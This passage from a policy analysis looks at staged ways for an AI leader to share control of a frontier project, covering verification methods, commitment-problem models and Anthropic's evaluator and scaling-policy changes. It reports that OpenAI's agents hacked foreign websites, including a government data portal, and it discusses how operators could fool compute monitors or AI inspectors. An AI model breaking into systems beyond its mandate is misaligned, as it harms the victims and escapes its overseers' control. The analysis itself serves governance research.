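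In the first stage, the two heads of state would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Their governments would also start tracking chips and begin research on verification. In the second stage, officials would set up secure channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. These reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before large training runs. In the third stage, the governments would negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are being used. The whole agreement would take effect in the fourth stage.

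This order avoids one of the mistakes of 1946, because the two governments would exchange information and try out inspection methods before they had to rely on them. But the stages have no dates and no test for completion. The fourth stage is also far more demanding than the earlier ones, which only prepare for it. It includes a ban on large training runs, monitoring of all but the smallest groups of AI chips, and restrictions on research. Even then, the United States and China would jointly limit what anyone could build, but neither would hand over its models to the other.

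*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) addresses the narrower question of what the British and American government institutes that test advanced AI models should share with similar institutes abroad. Thurnherr's answer depends on whether a leak would help others build more capable or dangerous systems, and on whether the information is commercially sensitive. By these criteria, testing software, standards for testing models and definitions of an AI incident are easy to share. Detailed test results and methods should be considered case by case. Model weights, algorithmic secrets and access to unreleased models fall into a "high trust" group, which the institutes should not share with the whole international network of institutes by default, though they might share some of it with particular allies.

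Thurnherr also points out that the institutes rely on companies' cooperation. If an institute passed on too much, companies with no legal duty to inform it might stop doing so. A government can share only what it has, so one that promised a handover would have the same problem unless it had legal power over the project.

### A sequence of nine steps

The table below lists nine possible steps in rough order, starting with those where the leader gives up the least. The partners' responses are suggestions, since Osgood's method lets the other side choose its own. The times are rough guesses at how long the first useful check would take.

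| The leader's step | What partners could do in return | How to check the leader's step | Time to check | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Send their own, and report attacks on their networks | Compare them with incidents that come to light in other ways | Months or years to discover an omission | It can stop sending them |
| Shared safety evaluations | Share their own results and testing tools | Repeat the tests on the released model | Weeks | Not the results already sent |
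| Resident outside evaluators | Admit evaluators to their own laboratories | Read what the evaluators publish, including complaints about access | A month or two to start, longer for findings | Yes, but not what the evaluators have learned |
| Notice of large training runs | Give notice of theirs | Ask the evaluators, and watch electricity use | The length of a run | It can stop giving notice |
| Declared and inspected computing power | Declare theirs, and supply records of chip production | Inspect sites and compare them with sales records | Six months to a year | It can expel inspectors, but they will know where the sites are |
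| Guaranteed model access | Pay, and slow down rival programmes | Have evaluators compare the partners' version with the leader's | Days | Yes, immediately |
| Votes on training and deployment | Put their own large training runs to the same votes | Monitor how chips are being used | Possibly years, until the methods are ready | Yes, while it controls the machines |
| Joint custody of weights | Pause rival programmes, and pay for secure buildings | Run the shared copy and compare its answers with the leader's | Days, once a secure building exists | Not if partners can run their copy |
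| Disclosure of training methods | Merge their remaining programmes into the project | Train a model with them | Months | No |

Even the least demanding step, giving notice of incidents, requires some negotiation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that in 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. Australia is a likely partner in a joint project, and with prompt notice its government would at least know that no hostile state was behind such an intrusion. Thurnherr thinks countries could easily share a definition of an incident, but puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in the "high trust" group, because they might reveal a company's weaknesses to thieves. The first notices could therefore be very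 short, giving only the time, the systems affected and whether the incident was over.

Test results become less sensitive once the model is on sale, so a leader could start by sharing them after release and later share them before release. It would have to be more careful with detailed methods, because a test for a dangerous ability often includes instructions for bringing that ability out, which would help someone who wanted to misuse the model. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, even an adversary should probably have it.

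The early steps build trust and also provide people and records for checking the later ones. For example, partners given access to a model could tell within minutes that the service was working, but not that it was the best model the leader had. IFP, an American think tank, warns in a 2026 report on automated AI research that the gap could widen between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public. Evaluators already working inside the project could tell the partners whether they were getting the same model as the leader's own staff.

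Votes are useful only to the extent that partners can check whether the leader obeys them, which depends on what they vote on. IFP suggests practice agreements for testing verification methods. One would allow a data centre to run AI models but not to train new ones from scratch. Another would allow a certain kind of further training only if its aim was to make the model safer, but IFP thinks that aim may be impossible to verify even in principle. Partners would therefore do better to vote on whether a training run goes ahead and how much computing power it gets than on its purpose.

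Joint custody would need buildings that could withstand a determined intelligence service. IFP cites estimates by RAND, an American research organisation, that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million at a larger scale. These sums are small for a frontier project. But according to IFP, well-resourced states can already steal weights from AI companies, and every partner with a copy would be another target for thieves. A leader could reasonably refuse this step until its partners' security was at least as good as its own.

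Training methods come last because they let partners build new models instead of only running old ones. They are also very hard to check. A leader could leave out an important detail, and partners whose first model turned out badly might not know whether to blame the leader or their own inexperience. Partners could first train a small model, which would cost less, but a method that works for a small model may not work for a large one.

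### Why weights cannot be counted down

Under START I, each missile a government destroyed reduced the number it could fire. Deleting copies of a model's weights has no such effect until the last one is gone, and nobody could prove that a given copy was the last. Training methods are even harder to get rid of, since engineers remember them and can take them to another employer.

A leader that shares weights keeps its own copy, so it may find this step easier to accept than giving up missiles or a canal. For the same reason, sharing weights does little to restrain the leader. Its partners cannot stop it from deploying the same model against their wishes or training a better one.

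Computing power is the part of an AI project most like a missile, because inspectors can count it. Chips have to be manufactured, use electricity and can't be in two places at once. A schedule could put 10 per cent of the leader's computing capacity under joint control in the first year, 25 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third, with inspectors checking each figure. The partners would also be able to see the chips that the leader still controlled.

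These percentages would still need regular revision. IFP reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling by a factor of at least ten each year. At that rate, a leader that kept only a tenth of its capacity could, a year later, train a model as good as one that would take all of its present capacity today. START I's negotiators did not face a comparable yearly increase in the power of each missile.

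### How far verification has got

The simplest method is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the inspection of data centres, chip factories and storage sites as currently deployable, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites an earlier study by Brundage and others, which described the most demanding level of auditing as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Audits at that level include short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

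Inspectors can count chips, but partners would also want to know what the chips were doing. IFP describes four main ways to find out without exposing all of the owner's secrets. It considers none of them mature and says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on the technical side of AI verification.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
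| Metering a data centre | Devices record power use and other signals, which differ between training a model and running one | The owner may disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the devices |
| Chips that report on themselves | Secure parts of the chip confirm what software it ran | Current chips can do this only to a limited extent |
| Spot checks | Software repeats a small sample of the work and compares the results with the owner's account | Developers have not yet turned most of these ideas into working prototypes |
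| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads secret records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then has its memory wiped | The owner may find ways to trick it |

Metering seems fairly easy if the owner is honest. Early evidence cited by IFP suggests that telling training from other work may be trivial when nobody tries to hide the difference, but nobody knows yet whether it works against an owner determined to cheat. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but they currently require far too much extra computation for large models. IFP therefore proposes a contest in which teams with real computer clusters make practice agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. This would be a useful test, though IFP admits that the contestants would be less skilled at cheating than a major intelligence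 service.

Until these methods improve, governments that want a reliable agreement will probably have to choose between intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections, and closing data centres. Allies might accept resident inspectors in a shared project, but the United States and China would find that much more difficult.

### Could either side prove that it has no secret project?

All four methods in the table apply only to declared data centres. They don't protect against a leader that trains its best model in a building the partners don't know about, or a partner that secretly continues a programme it promised to stop. Nuclear weapons negotiators also take this problem seriously, but a secret AI project could be harder to recognise because data centres have many legitimate uses.

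*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, with a separate group for those aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues would combine several sources, including chip makers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images, whistleblowers and espionage. A state would struggle to hide a project from all of these, since even secret government programmes usually get their chips from a supplier that keeps records.

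*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a finding that searchers could detect a site with about 10,000 top-end chips (H100-equivalents), but notes that this comes from a single analysis. Smaller sites might also be detectable. The paper says that researchers have not studied active concealment enough, and it does not consider how the United States and China would check each other.

Even 10,000 chips running in secret could pass the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs, 10²⁴ operations, in about three days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's usual rated speed. In a year the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 30 times what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took to train. The proposed agreement would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen is a sensible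 legal threshold, because that many chips would need about five years to reach the limit, but it is more than 600 times smaller than the 10,000-chip site in the single analysis.

Some of the chips might also be in another country. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. Inspecting every building in China would not have revealed this training run. The partners in a handover would therefore need records from cloud companies as well as a list of sites in each member country.

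A clean search makes a secret project less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose the partners initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader has a hidden site, and that their search has a 70 per cent chance of finding such a site in any year. After one year of finding nothing, the chance that a site exists falls to about 7 per cent, and after two years to about 2 per cent. If the site is well hidden and the yearly chance of finding it is only 30 per cent, the chance that it exists is still about 11 per cent after two years. These invented numbers illustrate why confidence takes time. IFP puts the American lead over China at only about eight months, so two years of searching could be longer than the lead that makes a secret project worth hiding.

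IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of this work, as they have for nuclear treaties. This might suit the United States, which has large agencies. Smaller partners often rely partly on American intelligence, which they could hardly use to check whether the United States was hiding a data centre from them. They could pool their own satellites and analysts, or ask for more inspectors to make up for their weaker intelligence.

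Partners would need to decide before the first inspection how to respond to a violation, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not discuss. If their only response to a suspicious building were to end the whole project, they would probably hesitate to do it, for the reasons Schelling gave. They could instead agree that an unexplained site would delay the next step by a certain number of months.

### The evaluator pledges

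One step in the sequence, embedding outside evaluators, has begun at the American AI company Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, its head, Dario Amodei, called for AI progress to slow down and committed the company to this step. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

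CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

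Anthropic withholds customer data, confidential exchanges with its lawyers and details of its models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when the need is great enough. METR's team also must not share what it learns with colleagues outside the arrangement. These precautions seem reasonable, but this step is still far from a handover. Anthropic was willing to let outsiders examine its safety practices and publish criticism of them, but it withheld part of the knowledge a partner would need to build a similar model.

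Six people may not be enough even for the narrower job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams. Two other security specialists in the article welcome the access. Krell also calls it a real step, but thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable.

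The pledge follows Osgood's rules quite closely. Anthropic announced it publicly, didn't make it depend on what its competitors did, and began carrying it out just over a month later. The step was small enough not to weaken the company's commercial position. It was also more informative than a purely symbolic gesture, because a company planning to hide serious risks would be reluctant to let six outsiders investigate and publish their findings.

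OpenAI responded by pledging to introduce a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord makes it harder to tell how much of any later response is due to Anthropic's example, since the companies also had to satisfy the government. Once OpenAI has carried out its promise, Osgood's method would call for a somewhat larger step, such as giving evaluators the architecture or letting the evaluators at the two companies compare their findings.

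### The American and Chinese exchanges

The United States and China agreed on a government dialogue about AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, after another summit in Washington, they announced they would use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese one calls it AI. Both governments said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

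By mid-November the two governments were still working on the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were establishing it and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

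When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement resembles the joint declaration in the first stage of Scher and colleagues' path. It would be very hard to verify, because neither country could watch the other's officers make decisions, and a human who approved every recommendation within seconds would still technically be involved.

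These exchanges fit Osgood's method less well than Anthropic's pledge does. The governments announced them publicly and presented them as part of a wider effort to improve relations, but they worked out the terms together, and neither made a concession before the other agreed to do the same. The exchanges were also slow. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on their hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech, while basic details of the AI channel were still missing more than seven weeks after its announcement.

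Osgood wanted initiatives to continue when tension rose elsewhere, and the talks did better here. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries objected. The meeting went ahead anyway, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. The chip rules may still have undone some of the goodwill, because a Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States was talking about shared risks while trying to extend its lead.

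That lead may have made the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more leeway to approve them. Osgood expected a "security base" to work this way. Chan also thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, so the same confidence may not make Trump willing to accept anything that would reduce the lead.

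Sheehan doubts that reciprocity is the right approach. Sheehan argues that binding reciprocal action is unlikely and that each country should make its own AI safer out of self-interest. China should not be able to trade better safety for looser chip export controls, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession would not succeed. Sheehan still considers talks worthwhile, since officials can learn whether the other side understands a risk and has thought seriously about dealing with it.

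This is a good argument against offering a government concessions in return for testing its own models. It is weaker for steps that mainly benefit others. A country has its own reasons to stop its AI agents from escaping, but fewer reasons to tell a rival when one does, and it might be more willing to if it expected the same in return. Reciprocity would matter even more for inspections and shared weights, which a country in the lead would otherwise have little reason to offer.

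None of the steps taken in 2026 transferred control of an AI project. METR can publish a finding that a model is dangerous, but it has no vote on whether Anthropic releases the model. The American and Chinese governments agreed to exchange information, but each can ignore what it receives. These steps are all in the first three rows of the nine-step table, where the leader gives up very little.

Either government could try a slightly larger step without a new agreement. It could announce that, for six months, whenever one of its country's AI agents broke into a foreign system, it would report the incident within three days of learning about it. It could then invite the other government to respond as it saw fit. The victims would often discover the break-ins themselves, so the other government could check at least some of the reports.

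## Will the leader's incentives change before the steps are finished?

A leader could start sharing control sincerely, keep its early promises, and still have good reason to stop halfway. How much it wants to share depends on what it needs from its partners and on who runs it, and either can change while inspectors are still checking the first few steps.

### When the leader no longer needs its partners

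Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how a growing advantage can ruin a bargain even when both sides know everything about each other and both would gain from it. In the model, two sides divide a stream of benefits. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can use some form of power to secure a share, but doing so destroys part of the total. The *bargaining surplus* is the total minus what each side could secure alone. If one side's power grows by more than this surplus from one round to the next, the bargain fails.

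In the invented project worth 100, the leader could get 50 by itself and the partners 10, so the surplus is 40. Suppose that during the next step, the leader's AI systems learn to do most of what the partners' researchers do, and the amount the leader could get by itself rises to 95. The leader will then accept no less than 95, so it can credibly promise the partners at most 5. The partners stay out, because they can get 10 that way. If the leader's amount had risen only to 80, it could have promised them up to 20, and the deal would have survived.

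Powell developed this argument to explain wars. A state that is losing ground may attack while it might still win, because it cannot rely on its rival's promises later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Partners who are allies of the leader would probably use their power less violently, by withholding chips or speeding up their own AI programmes. This would still waste much of what a joint project could have achieved.

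Powell discusses a model by James Fearon that offers some encouragement for gradual steps. Two states bargain over territory that itself affects who would win a war between them. Each concession makes the receiver stronger, and the receiver then demands more. The weakening state still never fights as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump can lead to war, for example if the next piece of land contains a mountain pass that decides who controls the region. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, the jump has to be fairly large. If war would destroy a fifth, war is certain only if the receiver's chance of winning rises by at least 25 percentage points at once.

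*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on the same problem, finds that even a relatively slow shift in power can cause a preventive war if it persists. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the stakes and that one side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the rise happens in one round, the other side is certain to fight when its discount factor is above about 0.83. Over four rounds, the threshold is about 0.96. Spreading out the change makes peace easier, but a very patient state may still fight because it compares its position now with its position at the end.

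### Why a leader that plans to cheat would take the early steps

Small concessions reveal little about a leader because almost any leader would make them. Patell and Guest show that even large sacrifices may reveal little if the leader expects to become dominant. They consider a government that wants to reassure rivals who might otherwise attack it first.

Suppose a government would lose 30 in a war, and that dominating its rivals later would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 now to prevent the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive government would therefore also be too large for the restrained one.

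This argument applies to costs that the government bears whatever it does afterwards, including payments made over many years. In a handover, revenue that the leader has already shared is such a cost. The partners would be more likely to leave than to go to war, but the comparison is similar, because a leader that plans to keep everything has more to gain from their staying until it is ready.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise is more useful. In this example, it would have to be at least 100 to deter the aggressive government. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be enough. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if their own country benefits. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. The penalty would probably not be zero, because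 a state with powerful AI could also become very rich while staying on good terms with other countries, and it would give up that option by ruling over them.

For the same reason, a leader's good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with much more power. It may have shared test results and admitted evaluators for three years, but it did so while it needed foreign chips and feared retaliation. No official has experienced the kind of advantage Patell and Guest have in mind, and they think rivals may assume the worst by default.

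### When the people in charge change

An honest leader can also become dishonest through a *type shift*, such as a change of president. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival otherwise convinced of the leader's good intentions will refrain from attacking only if the chance of a type shift is no greater than what the rival would lose in a war divided by what it would lose by being dominated.

If domination would be ten times as bad as a war, rivals would prefer war once the chance of domination exceeded 10 per cent. If a government had a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass that limit within four years. Frightened rivals therefore need an extremely reliable promise.

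Allies may be able to tolerate more risk. In the invented example, the partners needed only a one-in-four chance that the leader would keep its promise. With a 20 per cent chance of a type shift each year, they would still gain on average by joining a handover that took up to six years, but not a longer one. This assumes that they receive nothing until the end. The handover could take longer if it gave them something lasting each year.

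Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make a type shift less dangerous. Regular diplomacy can show whether a government's aims are changing, and a president can appoint officials with a record of restraint, although their successors may not share it. Laws last longer than appointments. A law might have helped Iran, because a new president could leave its agreement with the United States on his own authority. But the wording of a law matters. One American bill from 2014 would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat involving the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

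### How likely is such an advantage?

The calculations so far assume that the leader will probably gain overwhelming power if it waits. Patell and Guest avoid claiming this. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 20 per cent chance that the United States would use it against the rival. The combined chance is only 5 per cent, half the limit in the example above. The rival may also expect any advantage to be temporary.

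A leader that isn't sure its lead will last has a reason to share control while it can still get something in return, as the United States did with Intelsat. The power shift could therefore help a handover if the leader expects others to catch up, but it is dangerous if the leader expects to pull further ahead. Two leaders with the same technology could behave very differently as a result.

### If nobody knows when the leader will stop

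The worst case would be a change in incentives whose date both sides know in advance. Suppose both expect a new data centre to open after the sixth step, and expect the leader to be better off giving up no more control from then on. Neither side then has a reason to take the sixth step, because no later step depends on it. That removes the reason to take the fifth, and so on back to the first, as in any schedule with a fixed end.

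An uncertain date is better. Suppose that after each step there is a chance *h* that cooperation ends before the next one, for whatever reason. Each side then values the next step less, because it may never come. The basic condition for irreversible steps was that each had to be at least *c*/(*bd*) times the size of the one before, where *c* is the cost to the giver, *b* is the benefit to the receiver and *d* is the discount factor. With a chance of breakdown, this becomes

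*r* ≥ *c*/(*bd*(1 − *h*)).

The following table uses the same values as before (*b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.95) and the fastest possible schedule. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows the real values of these quantities.

| Chance of breakdown between steps | Smallest *r* | First step | Steps needed to pass 90% | Chance of getting that far | Average share handed over in the end |
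|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 47% | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 42% | 5 | 66% | 88% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 34% | 6 | 33% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 25% | 9 | 6% | 52% |

The risk can end the handover after any step. It also forces the two sides to proceed more slowly, which creates more points at which the handover could end. This is why a 30 per cent risk reduces the chance of passing 90 per cent so much.

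The last column is more encouraging. Even with a 30 per cent risk, the two sides hand over about half of the total on average, because neither can take back what it has already given. Half of the leader's computing power would be valuable to the partners, but half of a training method might not be.

If the risk is above about 47 per cent, neither side takes the first step. Uncertainty also stops helping if both sides know the risk will eventually rise above this level and stay there. Cooperation would be impossible from that point on, so the earlier steps would unravel too. A steadily growing lead could have this effect even if nobody knew when the leader would stop. To cooperate, the two sides would need some reason to think the risk might level off, such as a rival catching up or the leader's continued dependence on foreign chips.

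### Can the checks keep up with AI?

The risk of breakdown between steps depends partly on how long each step takes. In the nine-step sequence for an AI project, inspecting the leader's computing power might take up to a year. That is longer than the roughly eight-month lead that IFP thinks the United States has over China.

Anthropic has already had a similar problem with its own tests. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It therefore supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Partners who spent a year verifying that they had received the leader's best model might likewise finish after the leader had built a better one.

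It is harder to say how fast the leader's power is growing. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that speed, a one-year inspection would cover as much progress as a two-year inspection did before. But readers interpreted the threshold differently, and in April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify in its record of changes to the policy that it meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). Productivity could double without progress doubling, for example if researchers wrote code twice as fast but still had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

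The company had also found an earlier threshold difficult to apply. In February it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Foreign partners, who lack full access to the model, will be even less sure.

None of these measures directly shows how much power a leader would gain over other countries. A model that doubles the pace of research might not help its owner disarm a nuclear power. But it might make its owner less dependent on foreign researchers long before it had any military effect, and that alone could make the leader lose interest in a handover.

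Slowing down AI would give inspectors more time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a company roadmap of 19 October treats the speed of research and the safeguards on individual models as separate policy questions. This distinction would be useful in a handover, because a leader could follow every rule about releasing models while its internal research moved far ahead of schedule.

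### A pledge that changed under competition

Anthropic also withdrew a promise in its safety policy when circumstances changed. The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous and the safeguards that each level would require. The company committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It removed this commitment 29 months later, on 24 February 2026.

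Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's announcement adds that its tests had given ambiguous results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cites RAND's judgement that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers.

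In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. From the second version of the policy onwards, a clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

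Other people had relied on the promise. When Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust and counts the pause among many commitments the company abandoned. Both complaints seem fair even if the new policy is more realistic. An honest explanation would do little to comfort a partner that had closed a programme in return for the old promise.

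Anthropic dropped its pledge because it was afraid of falling behind, not because it had become dominant. A leader in a handover might stop sharing control for the same reason if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, since sharing takes time and gives spies more opportunities. Anthropic's remaining promise reflects this fear. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development for as long as safety requires, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A handover would have to continue whether the leader's advantage grew or shrank.

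Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A handover could easily have the same problem. A leader that had promised to share its weights once a model reached a certain level would have a reason to keep finding that the model fell short. Partners would be wise to let outside evaluators decide whether the model has reached that level.

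On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had said in April that it remained free to take such a step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which the company's head announced the pause, sets out principles for legislation as well as the company's own voluntary actions.

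The pause suggests that a company may do more than it has promised, just as the revision in February showed that it may do less. It still gives partners little to rely on, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause when it likes, and a pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from building better models for its own use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so the decision may not have been as costly as it looked. (Share prices move for many reasons, and delaying a product could still lose the company customers.)

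### Shorter steps and earlier transfers

One response is to take the steps more quickly. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the leader will stop cooperating. With one step a year, the fastest schedule in the illustration takes eight years to pass 90 per cent and has a 6 per cent chance of getting that far. With a step every three months, the risk between steps falls to about 9 per cent. The two sides can then pass 90 per cent in four steps over nine months, and have a 77 per cent chance of doing so.

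Shorter intervals require checks that take weeks instead of a year, and partners who can use what they receive almost at once. The first of the four steps would also be 45 per cent of the total, which a nervous leader might refuse. If the first step were 20 per cent and each later step were four fifths the size of the one before, the process would take 11 steps over two and a half years, and the chance of success would fall to about 41 per cent, which is still far better than 6 per cent. But shorter intervals do not help with something that cannot be divided, such as a working copy of the weights.

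The leader could instead make the important transfers early, while it still needs its partners. In the example based on Powell's model, the partners needed 10 to join, but the leader could credibly promise them only 5 for the period after its power had grown. They would be willing to join if it gave them at least another 5 beforehand, in a form it could not take back.

Computing power would serve this purpose, but votes alone would not, because the leader can ignore them while it controls the machines. If the leader moved a large part of its chips to its partners' territory, the partners would have something valuable even if the leader broke its promise, and the leader would gain less by going alone. Suppose this limited the value of going alone to 70 instead of 95. The increase would then be 20, well within the surplus of 40, and the rest of the bargain could continue.

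The leader would be hard to persuade to begin with such a large concession, because it would have to trust its partners not to seize the chips and to guard them against theft. It could also offset the transfer by filling new data centres at home as fast as it moved old chips abroad, so the transfer would have to be set as a share of its total capacity, and inspectors would have to check that total. Early transfer therefore makes most sense for a leader that already trusts its partners fairly well but doubts its own successors.

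### Assets in escrow

With *escrow*, the leader would hand something valuable to an independent third party and forfeit it by breaking its promise. A leader that keeps its promise gets the asset back, so it loses little. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal, but note that governments have hardly any experience using it this way.

A burst of economic growth could make a deposit of money trivial to the leader. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even using historical treasures, which AI would not make more plentiful. Their best candidate is a large number of AI chips in a country over which the leader has little control. The leader could keep using the chips remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader cheated.

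Deciding when to return a deposit is hard, because a leader that knows the date can wait until it has everything back and then cheat. This is a serious problem for a promise never to threaten other countries, which has no natural end. A handover is easier, because the third party could keep the deposit until the partners had a working model and enough chips to run and improve it.

A powerful leader might also try to take the deposit back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of cheating, so that the leader would have to act against the host and its partners at the same time. But the host would have to be willing to anger the most powerful country in the world, and a small neutral state might find reasons to wait for more evidence.

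### Splitting the weights

Forethought's proposal for a joint project would give each of its nine founding countries a part of the encrypted weights. Cryptographers can divide a key so that any six of the nine holders can rebuild it but five learn nothing useful. In principle, the leader then could not run the model without its partners' consent, and no single partner could steal it. This would give votes some physical enforcement, which they otherwise lack.

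The leader would have to start without its own complete copy of the weights, which is difficult because it trained the model. Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy, so the joint body would need to control the machines from the beginning of the training run and encrypt the weights there. A computer also has to decrypt the weights, at least inside the chip, to use them. Whoever controls the building could try to copy them then, so split keys would need secure hardware and guards from several countries.

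Even if this worked perfectly, it would protect only one model. A leader that knew how to train another could do so elsewhere and leave its partners guarding the old one. The leader might also object in good faith that four founders could refuse to supply their parts of the key during an emergency, and want a spare copy in case they did. If the partners allowed that, the leader could run the model without them.

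### Automatic penalties and built-in limits

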